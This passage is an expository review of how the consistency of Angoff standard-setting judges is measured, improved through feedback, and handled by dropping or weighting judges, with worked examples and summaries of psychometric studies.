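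A judge's ratings can also be inconsistent because they refer to different borderline levels, which is the sense used in *Detecting Intrajudge Inconsistency in Standard Setting*, a report on a related method. The constant judge's rating of .60 implies an ability of 1.25 on the hardest item and −1.79 on the easiest. The consistent judge's five ratings all imply abilities between −0.46 and 0.29.

Some judges produce large gaps without misjudging difficulty, because they rate how often a borderline examinee *should* succeed rather than how often one would. A surgeon might rate a question on a fatal drug interaction at .95 because nobody should qualify without knowing the answer, even if borderline candidates get it right 60 per cent of the time. The calculation treats that as a misspecification of .35, but it may be better described as a misunderstanding of the task, or as a demand that the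 Angoff method does not accommodate.

### A physics course and two medical examinations

In *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique*, van der Linden (1982) tried the method on a 25-item test from a tenth-grade physics course, which 156 pupils had taken. Eight judges used the Angoff method and nine used Nedelsky's. Only 18 of the items fitted the Rasch model well enough to use. He reports that the judges made serious errors of specification, and that the Nedelsky judges' errors were considerably larger. He suggests that judges frequently give a low probability of success to easy items and a high one to hard items.

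Part of the difference between the two methods arises because Nedelsky's scale has no values between .50 and 1, so even a well-informed judge must get some probabilities wrong. Even a perfect judge would also show some error, because with 156 pupils, an item's observed success rate has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points.

Four decades later, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) applied the same formulas at the University of Nottingham. Eight clinical academics rated two 90-item tests that 358 final-year medical students had taken. The judges saw no data on the students' performance. The analysis used the three-parameter model, which fitted every item.

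| | Range of E | Range of C | Mean C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | .12 to .16 | .74 to .81 | .78 |
| Test 2 | .10 to .15 | .75 to .83 | .79 |

Tavakol and colleagues describe these values of C as relatively high and conclude that the judges were fairly consistent. They add that the errors were smaller than those van der Linden had found. (Their discussion gives .14 as the largest error, but their own table goes up to .16.)

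Their article prints two judges' ratings of 20 items from each test, so readers can see where the errors arose. On item 14 of the first test, both judges were far too optimistic, rating it .80 and .75 when borderline students' chances under the model were only .31 and .36. When judges who rated separately miss the same item in the same direction, the item itself may be flawed, perhaps because it is ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. A programme would do well to check it before criticising the judges. Tavakol and colleagues also see the method as a way to find questions that need revision.

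### Why C needs a baseline

The constant judge in the invented example didn't distinguish between the items at all, yet scored .74, which is within the range of the Nottingham judges. The value is high because C is measured from a zero that only absurd ratings could reach. Among judges with a cut score of 3.0 on the five items, the least consistent possible would score .06, by rating the three hardest items as certain successes and the two easiest as certain failures.

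A fairer comparison is with a judge who has the same cut score but does not know which items are harder. The 20 printed items allow a partial test. In the next table, the last column replaces a judge's ratings of those items with that judge's average for them. This leaves the judge's total unchanged, so the model's probabilities also stay the same.

| Judge | C on the 20 printed items | C with the judge's average for every item |
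|---|---|---|
| Test 1, most consistent judge | .77 | .84 |
| Test 1, least consistent judge | .79 | .83 |
| Test 2, most consistent judge | .84 | .81 |
| Test 2, least consistent judge | .72 | .75 |

In three of the four cases, the judge would have scored higher by not distinguishing between the items. The most consistent judge on the first test had a C of .81 over all 90 items, but on the printed 20 this judge's ratings had a correlation of almost zero with the model's probabilities. The judge described as the least consistent did slightly better on them. (The article is unclear about who that was, since its text names judge 4 and its table judge 2.)

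The printed items cannot be typical of the whole test. Over all 90 items, the panel's average ratings correlated with the model's probabilities at .83 in the first test and .84 in the second, so the judges as a group knew a good deal about which items were harder. The calculation shows only that a judge can get a C of about .8 without such knowledge. Measuring how much better the Nottingham judges did than a constant judge would require the ratings of all 90 items.

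A simple remedy is to divide E by the constant judge's error instead of by M. In the five-item example that error is .18, so the consistent judge scores 1 − .04/.18 = .78, the constant judge 0 and the reversed judge −1. A positive value then means that the judge's ratings were closer to the measured probabilities than a single rating used for every item would have been.

C is also awkward for comparing judges or tests. M depends on how far the probabilities are from .50, and those probabilities change with the test and the judge's severity. The same error of .13 gives a C of .78 when M is .60 and .83 when M is .75. Small differences in C can also easily be due to chance. The gaps on the printed items suggest that a C from 90 items has a standard error of about .016, if the items are treated as a sample from a larger pool. A judge with a C of .79 is therefore not reliably more consistent than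 one with .77.

### The misplacement index

The similar-sounding misplacement index (MPI) differs from C in that it compares only the order of the items, not the sizes of the probabilities. Kaftandjieva, whose guide for the Council of Europe came out in 2004, developed the MPI in 2006 and first described it in the study that appeared in English in 2010.

She designed it for a different judging task. Language examinations in Europe often report results on a six-level scale from A1, the lowest, to C2. Her judges decide the lowest level at which an examinee could answer each item correctly. An item that the judge places at a lower level should be easier than one placed higher. For each item, the index counts the discrepancies, which are the other items that the judge has placed on the wrong side of it. The formula is

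MPI = 1 − (sum of discrepancies) / (sum over levels of n × (N − n))

where N is the number of items and n is the number that the judge placed at a given level. The second sum is the number of discrepancies that would arise if the judge had the order completely backwards.

Kaftandjieva's worked example has 27 items. The judge placed 9 at level A2, 12 at B1, 4 at B2 and 2 at C1. The largest possible number of discrepancies is 9 × 18 + 12 × 15 + 4 × 23 + 2 × 25 = 484. The judge made 146, so the index is 1 − 146/484 = .698. Each wrongly ordered pair counts twice, once for each of its items, so the judge put 169 of 242 pairs in the right order, or about 70 per cent.

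Some of the judge's errors were large. The judge placed the hardest item, which 16 per cent of examinees answered correctly, at B1, and an easier item, which 56 per cent answered correctly, at the higher level of C1. Kaftandjieva describes the judge as one of the leading judges in European language testing and says that most others do worse.

She proposes requiring an index above .50, which means the judge has more pairs right than wrong, and preferably above .70 when the cut score will decide what happens to individuals. The minimum is very weak, because half of judges who assigned these 27 items to the same four levels at random would pass it. Their indices would average .50, with a standard deviation of about .09, and only one or two in a hundred would exceed .70. The stricter criterion therefore excludes guesswork on a test of this length, but more of these judges would exceed it on a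 shorter test.

In *Avant STAMP CEFR English Proficiency Test*, Kollias (2025) used the index for two panels of 14 judges who matched reading and listening items to descriptions of the language levels. He calculated it for a pre-workshop task and both rounds of ratings. That task is close to the one Kaftandjieva designed the index for.

Angoff ratings can go into the same formula if each distinct rating counts as a level, but a judge who gives every item the same rating has no index, because both sums are zero. Kaftandjieva considers this harmless in her setting, where a judge who puts every item at one level cannot set a cut score, but such a judge can set one in the Angoff method.

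A judge can also put the items in the right order and still make a serious error of scale. Suppose a fourth judge rates the five items .58, .59, .60, .61 and .62. The order is perfect, so the index is 1, yet the ratings are almost as far from the model's probabilities as the constant judge's. This is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which judges overestimate students' success on difficult questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Tavakol and colleagues cite a study by Impara and Plake that found this pattern. For a test made up only of hard items, such judges would set too high a cut score.

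### Correlations

The most familiar check is to correlate a judge's ratings with the items' success rates. The next table compares this correlation with the other measures for the invented judges.

| Judge | C | Improvement on the constant judge | MPI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | .94 | .78 | 1 | .98 |
| Right order, ratings from .58 to .62 | .76 | .07 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Constant | .74 | 0 | None | None |
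| Reversed | .49 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The judge with the narrow range of ratings has a higher correlation than the consistent judge, although the consistent judge's ratings are much closer to the true values. Shifting all the ratings by the same amount or compressing them proportionally does not change the correlation, so it should be reported with a measure of distance such as E.

When judges use only a few levels, the usual correlation coefficient is unsuitable and rank correlations cannot reach 1. In Kaftandjieva's example, a fictitious judge who knew the items' order perfectly reached only .93 on Spearman's coefficient and .83 on Kendall's. The real judge in the example scored .43 and .32. In separate correlations for each level, the real judge's placements matched the data best at A2 and much less closely at B1 and B2. Kaftandjieva thinks such figures are useful in training because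 they show which levels a judge needs to study again.

The comparison group matters too. Many programmes have only the success rates of all examinees, and an item that is easier for the average examinee can be harder for the borderline one. The three-parameter model allows this, whereas the Rasch model keeps the order of difficulty the same at every ability. For example, if guessing is ignored, an examinee with an ability of −1 has a 38 per cent chance on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and a 5 per cent chance on an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. At an ability of 2, the chances are 73 and 95 per cent. If most examinees are strong, a judge who correctly sees that the first item is easier for a borderline examinee will appear to have the order wrong.

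We can learn little about any one judge from correlations for a whole panel. The Nottingham figures of .83 and .84 use the average of eight ratings for each item, and averaging removes much of the individual error. A panel can have a high correlation even if one member ranks the items in reverse order of difficulty.

### Fit statistics and logical checks

Other researchers apply a Rasch model to the ratings themselves. In the many-faceted version, each rating depends on the judge's severity and on how hard the panel considers the item. Kaliski and colleagues (2013), cited by Tavakol and colleagues, applied this model to the Advanced Placement examination in environmental science, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. The model predicts each judge's rating of each item. Fit statistics then compare the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings with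 the random variation the model predicts. A value near 1 is normal, and a value well above 1 indicates that a judge's ratings are erratic even after accounting for severity.

These fit statistics compare the judge with the other judges, unless the analyst fixes the item difficulties at values from examinees' results. Judge D would probably stand out, because the rest of that panel ranked the items in roughly the right order. But if nine judges thought a hard question was easy and a tenth knew from teaching the topic that students get it wrong, the tenth judge's rating would produce the large residual. These statistics are therefore closer to a check on interjudge consistency, even though the programme calculates one for each judge.

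Judges can be checked in finer detail if they rate every answer option, as in *Detecting Intrajudge Inconsistency in Standard Setting*. A judge might say that 60 per cent of borderline examinees would choose the correct answer, 25 per cent the first wrong answer, 10 per cent the second and 5 per cent the third. The method compares each figure with what a consistent judge would have stated. It can reveal a judge who is right about how hard the question is but wrong about which mistakes examinees make. However, it requires several times as many judgments from people who may already find it difficult to estimate one probability per item.

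DeMauro and Powers (1993), in *Logical Consistency of the Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, observed that standards are hard to defend but that almost everyone could agree on certain minimum requirements, including logical consistency. They applied an approach suggested by Michael Kane to the ratings for an American licensing test in school psychology.

If the borderline examinee is someone whose score just reaches the cut, examinees with that score should answer each item correctly at about the rate the panel predicted. A programme can check this without an item response model by looking at examinees who scored within a mark or two of the cut. There are usually few of them, and with only 20, an item's success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. If its assumptions hold, an item response model gives steadier estimates because it uses every examinee's answers.

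### What each check requires

| Check | Examinees' results | A model that fits | Kind of error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and C | Needed | Needed | Constant ratings, unless a baseline accompanies C |
| Misplacement index | Needed | Not needed | Ratings in the right order but too close together |
| Correlation with success rates | Needed | Not needed | The same, and a uniform shift |
| Rasch fit of the ratings | Not needed | Needed, for the ratings | Mistakes that most of the panel shares |
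| Success rates near the cut | Needed | Not needed | Small errors, when few examinees score there |

Every check except the fit statistics depends on examinees' results, which a new test does not have. Tavakol and colleagues suggest that programmes could review their standard setting before applying it to a test. That would work only if examinees had already answered the items, in an earlier examination or a trial. Trial results can mislead if the volunteers tried less hard than real candidates.

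The check also requires items to fit the model. Tavakol and colleagues acknowledge that a programme must exclude items that do not fit, so the check covers only part of the test. Van der Linden's study excluded 7 of the 25 items. The judges had rated those items too, but C does not measure how well they rated them. Badly written items are both more likely to misfit and harder to judge, so excluding them may make judges look more consistent than they were.

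A more flexible model excludes fewer items but needs more data. The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally well and that nobody guesses, which is unlikely on a multiple-choice test. The three-parameter model drops both assumptions but has to estimate three parameters per item. For 90 items, that means estimating 270 parameters from 358 students, when common advice is to have about a thousand. The guessing parameter is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the few very weak students. Any error in these estimates carries over into the probabilities used to check the judge.

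Even with good data, C and E have the same value for a consistent judge who would pass nearly everyone and a consistent judge who would fail nearly everyone. They can show that a judge's ratings describe one borderline examinee, but choosing that examinee remains a matter of judgment. The item-by-item gaps are often more useful than either index because they give the judge something specific to reconsider. Testing programmes have often given Angoff judges feedback on their consistency. *Non-numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure* (Harrison, 2015) started from the need for more evidence on whether such feedback has its intended effect.

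## Experiments that try to make judges more consistent

Telling judges which of their ratings are inconsistent may not improve their judgment. Judges who rate the same items twice may do better the second time because they have had practice, so a test of whether feedback helps needs a comparison group that repeats the ratings without feedback.

### Feedback without numbers

Harrison (2013), in *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure*, ran an experiment with 36 people who had taught at secondary level or above. In each of three rounds, they estimated how likely a barely proficient examinee was to answer each of 50 vocabulary items correctly. Between rounds, 18 randomly chosen judges received feedback on the consistency of their estimates, and the other 18 did a different task. The experiment took 23 sessions, with fewer than two judges in each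 on average, so the judges had little opportunity to influence each other.

The feedback was about individual items but contained no numbers, so judges had no success rate to copy. It was meant to make each judge's ratings fit that judge's own idea of the borderline examinee, so a strict judge could follow it and remain strict. Van der Linden's index of consistency is also based on comparing a judge's ratings with that judge's own idea of the borderline examinee.

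Harrison measured each judge's consistency in every round and compared how much the two groups changed. The judges who received feedback improved significantly more (p < .001). In the 2015 article on the experiment, Harrison reports that the effect was stronger after the first round than after the second. Judges may have corrected their worst ratings first, leaving less to improve.

Harrison found that this kind of feedback did not reduce agreement between judges, though it could have, because each judge adjusts to a different borderline examinee. The judges' cut scores became more varied over the rounds without feedback, while their idiosyncratic disagreements about particular items diminished with it. In the dissertation, unexplained variance, which includes those disagreements, fell from 36 to 23 per cent between the first and third rounds. The fixed-item standard error of the cut score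 fell much less, from 1.49 to 1.38, because with 50 items it depends mainly on severity, which this feedback does not address.

A fall from 1.49 to 1.38 reduces the error variance by 14 per cent. A panel of 10 would have to grow to almost 12 judges to achieve the same reduction, which matches Harrison's estimate that feedback improves precision about as much as adding two judges. For a programme that already has the data, feedback may be cheaper than recruiting two more experts, but the gain in precision is modest.

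### Discussion and training compared with data

Many programmes give judges numerical data on how examinees performed. *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014) describes a 2002 study by Clauser, Swanson and Harik that followed three groups of judges through training, discussion and a review of the data. Discussion brought the ratings within each group closer together, but they still matched the items' measured difficulty no better than before training. The match improved only after the judges saw the data.

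Clauser, Harik and colleagues found the same pattern in 2009. Discussion made judges' ratings correlate more strongly with each other, but not with measured difficulty. The correlation with difficulty rose substantially after the judges saw how examinees in five score groups, including two near the cut score, had performed. Both studies compared successive stages, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of rating the items again. Practice is a less likely explanation, though, because the correlation with difficulty did not improve after discussion.

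Frame-of-reference training is meant to improve judgments before the real ratings begin. Trainers give judges a shared description of the borderline examinee, have them rate practice items, and explain where their ratings depart from the description. Fehrmann, Woehr and Arthur studied this training for Angoff judges in 1991. A shared description should mainly reduce differences in severity, which Harrison's feedback left in place. Peabody suggests that the differences between the three groups in the 2002 study may have started in training, when the groups discussed the minimally acceptable person.

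Experiments with such training can also test whether judges learn anything they can apply to other items. If trained judges estimate difficulty more accurately on items for which they have seen no data, the improvement cannot come from copying the data.

### When better consistency may only be copying

Judges' ratings will match the measured difficulties more closely if the judges simply copy the difficulties they have been shown, so a higher consistency score may show only that they followed the data. *The Influence of Performance Data on Awarders' Estimates in Angoff Awarding Meetings* describes a similar concern among researchers that discussion or data may produce artificial agreement between judges, leaving a cut score that no longer reflects what they think.

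Harrison's judges had no numbers to copy, which partly answers the objection. But judges can also follow feedback mechanically if it shows the direction of their errors. The invented judge rated five items at .60 each, when the model's probabilities were .30, .45, .60, .75 and .90. If feedback marked the first two ratings as too high and the last two as too low, and the judge moved each by .10 in the direction indicated, the index of consistency would rise from .74 to .86, although the judge might have no better idea why the items differ.

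Copying the feedback may still be useful. If the feedback is relative to each judge's own borderline examinee, judges can correct their mistakes about item difficulty without giving up their own standard. But judges who only copy will make the same mistakes on next year's items, for which they may have no data.

The risk is greater when the data describe a borderline examinee chosen by someone else. The physicians in Peabody's studies saw the success rate expected of a candidate at the *existing* pass mark, so a physician who copied every figure would have recommended keeping that pass mark. Suppose the judges' initial cut scores average 75 per cent and the existing pass mark is 65 per cent. If each judge moves halfway towards the data, the average falls to 70 per cent. The calculated standard error also halves, as in the earlier example of judges who converge after a discussion, but only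 because the judges have moved towards the old standard.

Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, compared the cut scores that 18 panels recommended before and after seeing performance data. The judges' cut scores varied less after they saw the data, and in most of the exercises the cut score changed enough to make a nontrivial difference to the failure rate. The changes were not consistent enough in direction to support an earlier suggestion that data generally lower cut scores.

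### Giving judges false data

Researchers can detect copying by giving judges wrong figures for some items. Suppose a judge rates two similar items at .50, and borderline examinees answer each correctly 60 per cent of the time. The researcher reports .60 for one and .40 for the other. A judge who copies will move equally towards both figures, while one who uses the data to reconsider the ratings should be readier to accept the true figure.

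In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave judges partly inaccurate performance data in two studies for a medical licensing examination. In the first, they raised or lowered the reported success rates for about half the items by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In the second, they replaced the results for half the items with those of other items. In both studies, judges changed their ratings substantially whether or not the data were accurate.

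This is strong evidence that judges can follow data without recognising whether the data are right, so a programme cannot rely on its judges to notice errors. It does not show that accurate data are harmful, because a judge who follows them still ends up closer to the true success rate.

In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) warned three panels of judges that some of the performance data were wrong, without saying which. The warning made the judges rely on the data less than judges in earlier, similar studies had, but the accuracy of the data still had little apparent influence on how much they changed their ratings.

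The errors in Peabody's third study were larger and accidental. A faulty formula subtracted every expected success rate from 100 per cent, so that 90 per cent became 10 and 60 became 40. Forty-six physicians used these figures while setting a real pass mark. Working alone online, they answered each of 120 questions, rated it, saw the correct answer and the false figure, and then gave a final rating.

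Peabody concludes that most of the physicians ignored the false figures almost entirely, and that earlier findings may not apply to such large discrepancies. The results partly support this. Only six judges followed the figures closely, with final correlations from .65 to .94, but the correlation rose by at least .1 for 36 of the 46 (78 per cent). In Peabody's two studies with accurate data, it rose that much for only 26 and 65 per cent of judges, although their ratings matched the data better at the start, leaving less room to improve.

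Peabody also found no significant change in the average rating. This is only weak evidence that judges ignored the figures, because upside-down data would raise some ratings and lower others, which could cancel out. The study had no comparison group that saw correct figures for the same questions, so it cannot show how much of the change in individual ratings the error caused.

### How well the judges know the answers

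In all three of Peabody's studies, judges changed their ratings more on questions they had answered incorrectly. In one study with accurate data, 168 physicians rated either an easy set of questions or a harder one. Those with the easy set changed their ratings by an average of 4.6 points on questions they got wrong and 1.0 on those they got right. With the harder set, the average changes were 5.3 and 1.8 points.

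A judge who has just got a question wrong has good reason to reconsider how easy it is, so discovering the mistake may have caused some of the change. But this comparison is observational, because nobody can randomly assign judges to know an answer. The judges' first ratings may also have been furthest from the data on the questions they missed, and so needed the most correction.

Knowing the answer to an item seems to affect judges' ratings even before they receive any feedback. Chang and colleagues reported in 1994 that judges set higher standards for items they could answer themselves. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items and then rate them, and found significantly lower ratings for items the judges had answered incorrectly. Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff‐Style Standard Setting Judgments*, still found an effect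 after allowing for how hard the judges considered each item and how strict each judge was.

A second study in the 2016 article tested whether giving judges the correct answers would have the same effect as the judges already knowing them. Receiving the answers did not appear to change their ratings, so a programme cannot assume that an answer key will make up for a judge's lack of knowledge.

Peabody and Wind (2019), in *Exploring the Influence of Judge Proficiency on Standard‐Setting Judgments*, found a different pattern on easy items. Judges who answered these items wrongly tended to rate them as easier than expected, while those who answered correctly gave ratings within the normal range of variation. Some judges may have confidently chosen a wrong answer and assumed that others would find the item easy too. The study is observational, so it cannot test that explanation. Since the direction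 of the effect seems to vary, a programme should not simply add points to the ratings of judges who do badly on the test.

### Designs that can distinguish copying from judgment

The table compares what researchers controlled in each study and whether the design can separate copying from better judgment.

| Study | What the researchers controlled | Can it detect copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Which judges received feedback | Not by itself |
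| Clauser, Swanson and Harik | The order of training, discussion and data | No |
| Clauser, Mee and Baldwin | Which items had false data | Yes |
| Mee and colleagues | Which items had false data | Yes |
| Peabody, false figures | Nothing, since the error was accidental | Only partly |
| Chang and colleagues; Peabody and Wind | Nothing about who knew the answers | No |

Practice probably does not explain the improvement, because Harrison assigned judges to the groups at random and both groups rated the items three times. The experiment does not show whether judges understood the items better or only followed the feedback. A third group, given false feedback about randomly chosen items, could help answer this. If its judges changed sound ratings as readily as the others changed poor ones, they would be following the feedback without understanding the items better.

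False feedback tests whether judges can recognise an error, but not whether they learn from accurate feedback. To test that, a researcher could give feedback on a random half of the items and measure consistency on the other half. Consistency should improve on both halves if judges have gained a better sense of difficulty, but only on the first if they have just copied the feedback. The comparison group would still be needed, because practice could also improve consistency on the items without feedback.

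Peabody's studies hint that feedback on one question can affect ratings of others. Judges saw a success rate for each question before moving on to the next, so their initial ratings of later questions could reflect what they had learned from earlier ones. When the data were accurate, initial ratings had average correlations of .60 and .37 with the true success rates. In the study with false figures, the correlation was close to zero. (The published averages for that study, −.10 with the false figures and −.08 with the true ones, cannot both be right, because the two sets of figures mirror each other and must give correlations of opposite sign.) The false figures may have damaged the judges' general sense of difficulty, but that study also used different judges and different questions. Comparing initial ratings from early and late in each study would be a better test, provided the researchers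 had put the questions in random order.

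## What happens when inconsistent judges are dropped or given less weight

Feedback can help a judge only while the panel is meeting. Afterwards, an examinations board can only change how it combines the judges' ratings, by leaving a judge out, limiting the influence of extreme cut scores, or giving some judges more weight than others.

### Five judges under different rules

Suppose five judges set cut scores of 52, 60, 62, 64 and 72 per cent. The table shows the cut score under four rules, along with the standard error from the usual formula if the remaining judges are treated as the whole panel.

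| Rule | Judges counted | Cut score | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all judges | 5 | 62 | 3.2 |
| Mean without the highest | 4 | 59.5 | 2.6 |
| Mean without the lowest | 4 | 64.5 | 2.6 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 3 | 62 | 1.2 |

Dropping the judge with the highest cut score makes the panel look more precise, but it doesn't show whether that judge misunderstood the task or had good reasons to expect more of candidates. The four remaining judges are also no longer the random sample that the formula assumes.

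If judges' cut scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation as these five, 7.2 points, always dropping the highest of five judges would give cut scores with a standard error of about 3.3 points, slightly more than keeping all five. It would also lower the cut score by about 2.1 points on average.

The trimmed mean doesn't favour either side, but its calculated error of 1.2 points is far too small. Under the same assumptions, its true error is about 3.4 points, and the median's is about 3.9. In a large panel, however, the median becomes as precise as the ordinary mean once about one judge in ten comes from a group whose cut scores vary three times as widely as the other judges'.

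Many screening rules remove judges whose cut scores are more than about two standard deviations from the panel's mean. On a small panel such a rule may never remove anyone, because an extreme judge also increases the standard deviation. With five judges, no cut score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. If the highest of the five judges had set a cut score of 100 instead of 72, that score would still be only 1.73 standard deviations from the mean.

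### Removing judges for severity

In the study that matched reading and listening items to European language levels, Kollias excluded any judge whose severity in the second round was more than 1.96 standard deviations from the panel's mean. The judges were not using the Angoff method, but the screening works the same way. The rule removed one of the 14 reading judges and two of the 14 listening judges, and the later checks on error and agreement covered only those who remained.

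If severity is normally distributed, this rule would remove about one judge from every two panels of 14, even if all the judges did their work properly. The judges it removed for being unusually severe or lenient also seem to have understood the language levels. Every judge sorted descriptions of the levels before the workshops, and the lowest score on the misplacement index was .81, above the required .70.

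The listening panel may have met its precision target only because two judges were excluded. Kollias required the standard error of the cut score to be no more than half the test's measurement error, and reported a ratio of 0.38. Based on the published spread of the 12 remaining judges and how far from the mean a judge had to be to be excluded, the ratio for all 14 would have been at least 0.46. If the two excluded judges were both severe or both lenient, it would have been above 0.5 and the panel would have missed the target.

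Applying the rule again would have removed a third listening judge. The 12 remaining judges had a mean severity of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.77, which puts the new upper limit at 2.34, and the most severe judge was at 2.58. Removing outliers narrows the spread, so judges who were acceptable the first time can become outliers the second. Anyone setting a screening rule therefore has to specify how many times it will be applied.

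An alternative to removing judges is to correct their ratings for severity. Kollias reports that the many-faceted Rasch model minimised the effect of judges' biases on the final item ratings. Correction helps when judges rate different items, because a severe judge would otherwise make the items they rated look easier than the others. When every judge rates every item, it barely changes the cut score. In the example of five judges, a full correction would lower 72 to 62 and raise 52 to 62, which would leave the mean unchanged and reduce the calculated standard error to a meaningless zero.

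### Removing judges for inconsistency

Removing a judge for inconsistency depends on how closely the judge's ratings follow item difficulty, not on their total. Judge D, in the earlier example, ranked four items in reverse order of difficulty. Removing this judge would hardly move the cut score and would raise the calculated standard error. The panel would therefore look less precise, even though its ratings would follow item difficulty more closely.

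Dropping inconsistent judges or giving them less weight will often change the cut score only slightly if those judges err in different directions. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, looked for bias in ratings from a 2005 pilot study for the mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Bias is the gap between the cut score a judge intended and the one the judge's ratings produced. It could greatly change the percentage of students above the cut for some judges, but for Angoff panels as a whole its effect was large only at the lowest of the three cut scores. Wyse also found that bias was more of a concern in earlier rounds, so a judge who looks unsuitable after the first round may not need to be removed after the last.

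Clauser, Clauser and Hambleton tested the use of consistency more directly in *Increasing the Validity of Angoff Standards Through Analysis of Judge-Level Internal Consistency* (2014). They compared each judge's ratings with the success rates of examinees at a given level of proficiency. The correlation was high for some judges and essentially zero for others. The researchers weighted the judgments rather than dropping the weaker judges. This made the panels' ratings more consistent with item difficulty and brought the results of different panels closer together.

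The improvement in consistency is unsurprising, because giving more weight to ratings that follow the data makes the average follow the data too. The agreement between panels is better evidence that weighting helps, because unequal weights normally make a panel's average less stable. If panels converge anyway, the less consistent judges were probably adding error, although a few panels could converge by chance.

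A simpler rule is to drop any judge whose ratings have a low correlation with item difficulty. On a short test, this will remove some good judges by chance. Suppose a judge's correlation would be .5 over a very large pool of items, and the board drops anyone below .3. The judge would be dropped about one time in six on a test of 20 items, but only about one time in a hundred on a test of 100 items. A board that uses a cut-off should therefore choose it with the number of items in mind.

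### When the problem is a few unfamiliar items

A judge may be inconsistent only because some items lie outside the judge's field. A cardiologist, for example, may rate heart questions well but have little idea how hard a dermatology question is. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) examined the usual requirement that every judge rate every item. Judges may see unfamiliar items as harder than they are, and the results suggested that the requirement can lower passing scores. Dropping the cardiologist would remove the dermatology ratings, but also the good ratings of heart questions.

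*Examination of the Application of Item Response Theory to the Angoff Standard*, a 2013 dissertation, explored letting judges skip such items. Skipping can distort the ordinary calculation because the remaining items may be harder or easier than the whole test. In the five-item example used earlier to explain the Rasch model, a borderline examinee with an ability of 0 has success probabilities of .30, .45, .60, .75 and .90. A judge with this examinee in mind should set a cut score of 3.0 out of 5, or 60 per cent. If the judge finds the fourth item unfamiliar and rates it .35 instead of .75, the cut score falls to 52 per cent. If the judge skips it, the other four ratings average 56 per cent, which is still too low because the skipped item was fairly easy.

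An item response model solves this by finding the ability that matches the ratings the judge did give. The four ratings add up to 2.25, which is the score an examinee with an ability of 0 is expected to get on those four items. That examinee's expected score on all five items is 3.0. The dissertation found that this approach removed the systematic error that came from making every judge rate every item, but did not make passing scores more reliable than the ordinary method did.

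The approach depends on judges skipping items because they don't know the content, not because they have trouble deciding. It also needs measured difficulties for all the items. If those exist, a board can discard a judge's weakest ratings and keep the rest.

### What unequal weights cost

Giving inconsistent judges less weight seems gentler than dropping them, but it also reduces the effective size of the panel. Suppose each judge's cut score has the same variance V and the judges are independent. If judge i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the panel's cut score is

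V × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = V × Σw²

If judges are independent and each judge's cut score has variance V, the weighted mean of their cut scores has variance VΣw², where the weights w sum to 1. The mean for a panel of n equally weighted judges has variance V / n. These variances are equal when n is 1 / Σw², so 1 / Σw² is the effective number of judges.

If five judges have weights of .4, .3, .1, .1 and .1, the squared weights add up to .28. Since 1 / .28 = 3.6, the weighted average is as precise as an average of 3.6 equally weighted judges. With a standard deviation of 7.2 points between judges, the standard error rises from 3.2 under equal weights to 3.8. Dropping one judge sets that judge's weight to zero and divides the rest equally, which gives an effective number of 4.

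Weighting can still reduce the error if the judges with more weight are sufficiently more precise. How much more depends on the length of the test. For the medical lecturers who rated 120 questions, the judge component was 52.64 and the interaction component, which includes inconsistency about particular questions, was 209.50. Suppose a consistent lecturer had half that interaction component and an inconsistent one had double. The variance of their cut scores would be:

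consistent: 52.64 + 104.75 / 120 = 53.5

inconsistent: 52.64 + 419.00 / 120 = 56.1

The most precise average weights each judge in inverse proportion to this variance, so the consistent lecturer should get only about 5 per cent more weight than the inconsistent one. On a ten-question test, the consistent lecturer would get about 50 per cent more. In the simulation by Shulruf and colleagues, the precision of the cut score also depended more on the judges' stringency than on their accuracy.

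Strong weights therefore need a justification other than random error. They could be justified if inconsistent judges make mistakes that don't cancel, such as overrating the hard items on a test that has many of them. Giving these judges less weight would then reduce bias, which might be worth a somewhat larger standard error.

The effect of weighting also depends heavily on the measure of consistency. For the eight Nottingham judges in the study by Tavakol and colleagues, van der Linden's index ranged from .74 to .81 on the first test. Weights proportional to those values would be almost equal, and the effective number of judges would be 7.99 out of 8. If the board instead weighted judges by how much better they did than someone who gave every item the same rating, some weights could be close to zero.

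### Cooke's performance weighting

The best-developed system for weighting experts comes from outside educational testing. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, designed his "classical model" for risk assessments with little data, such as those for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not.

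For each question, an expert usually gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The analyst gives the answers to the seed questions two scores. The calibration score is high if the true values fall below, between and above the expert's numbers about as often as they should. If four of ten true values fall outside the expert's range, calibration is poor, because a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The information score is higher for narrower ranges.

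An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined judgment the best score on the seed questions.

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. They therefore also calculated weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. If the two approaches were equally good, a result this favourable would occur less than one time in a thousand.

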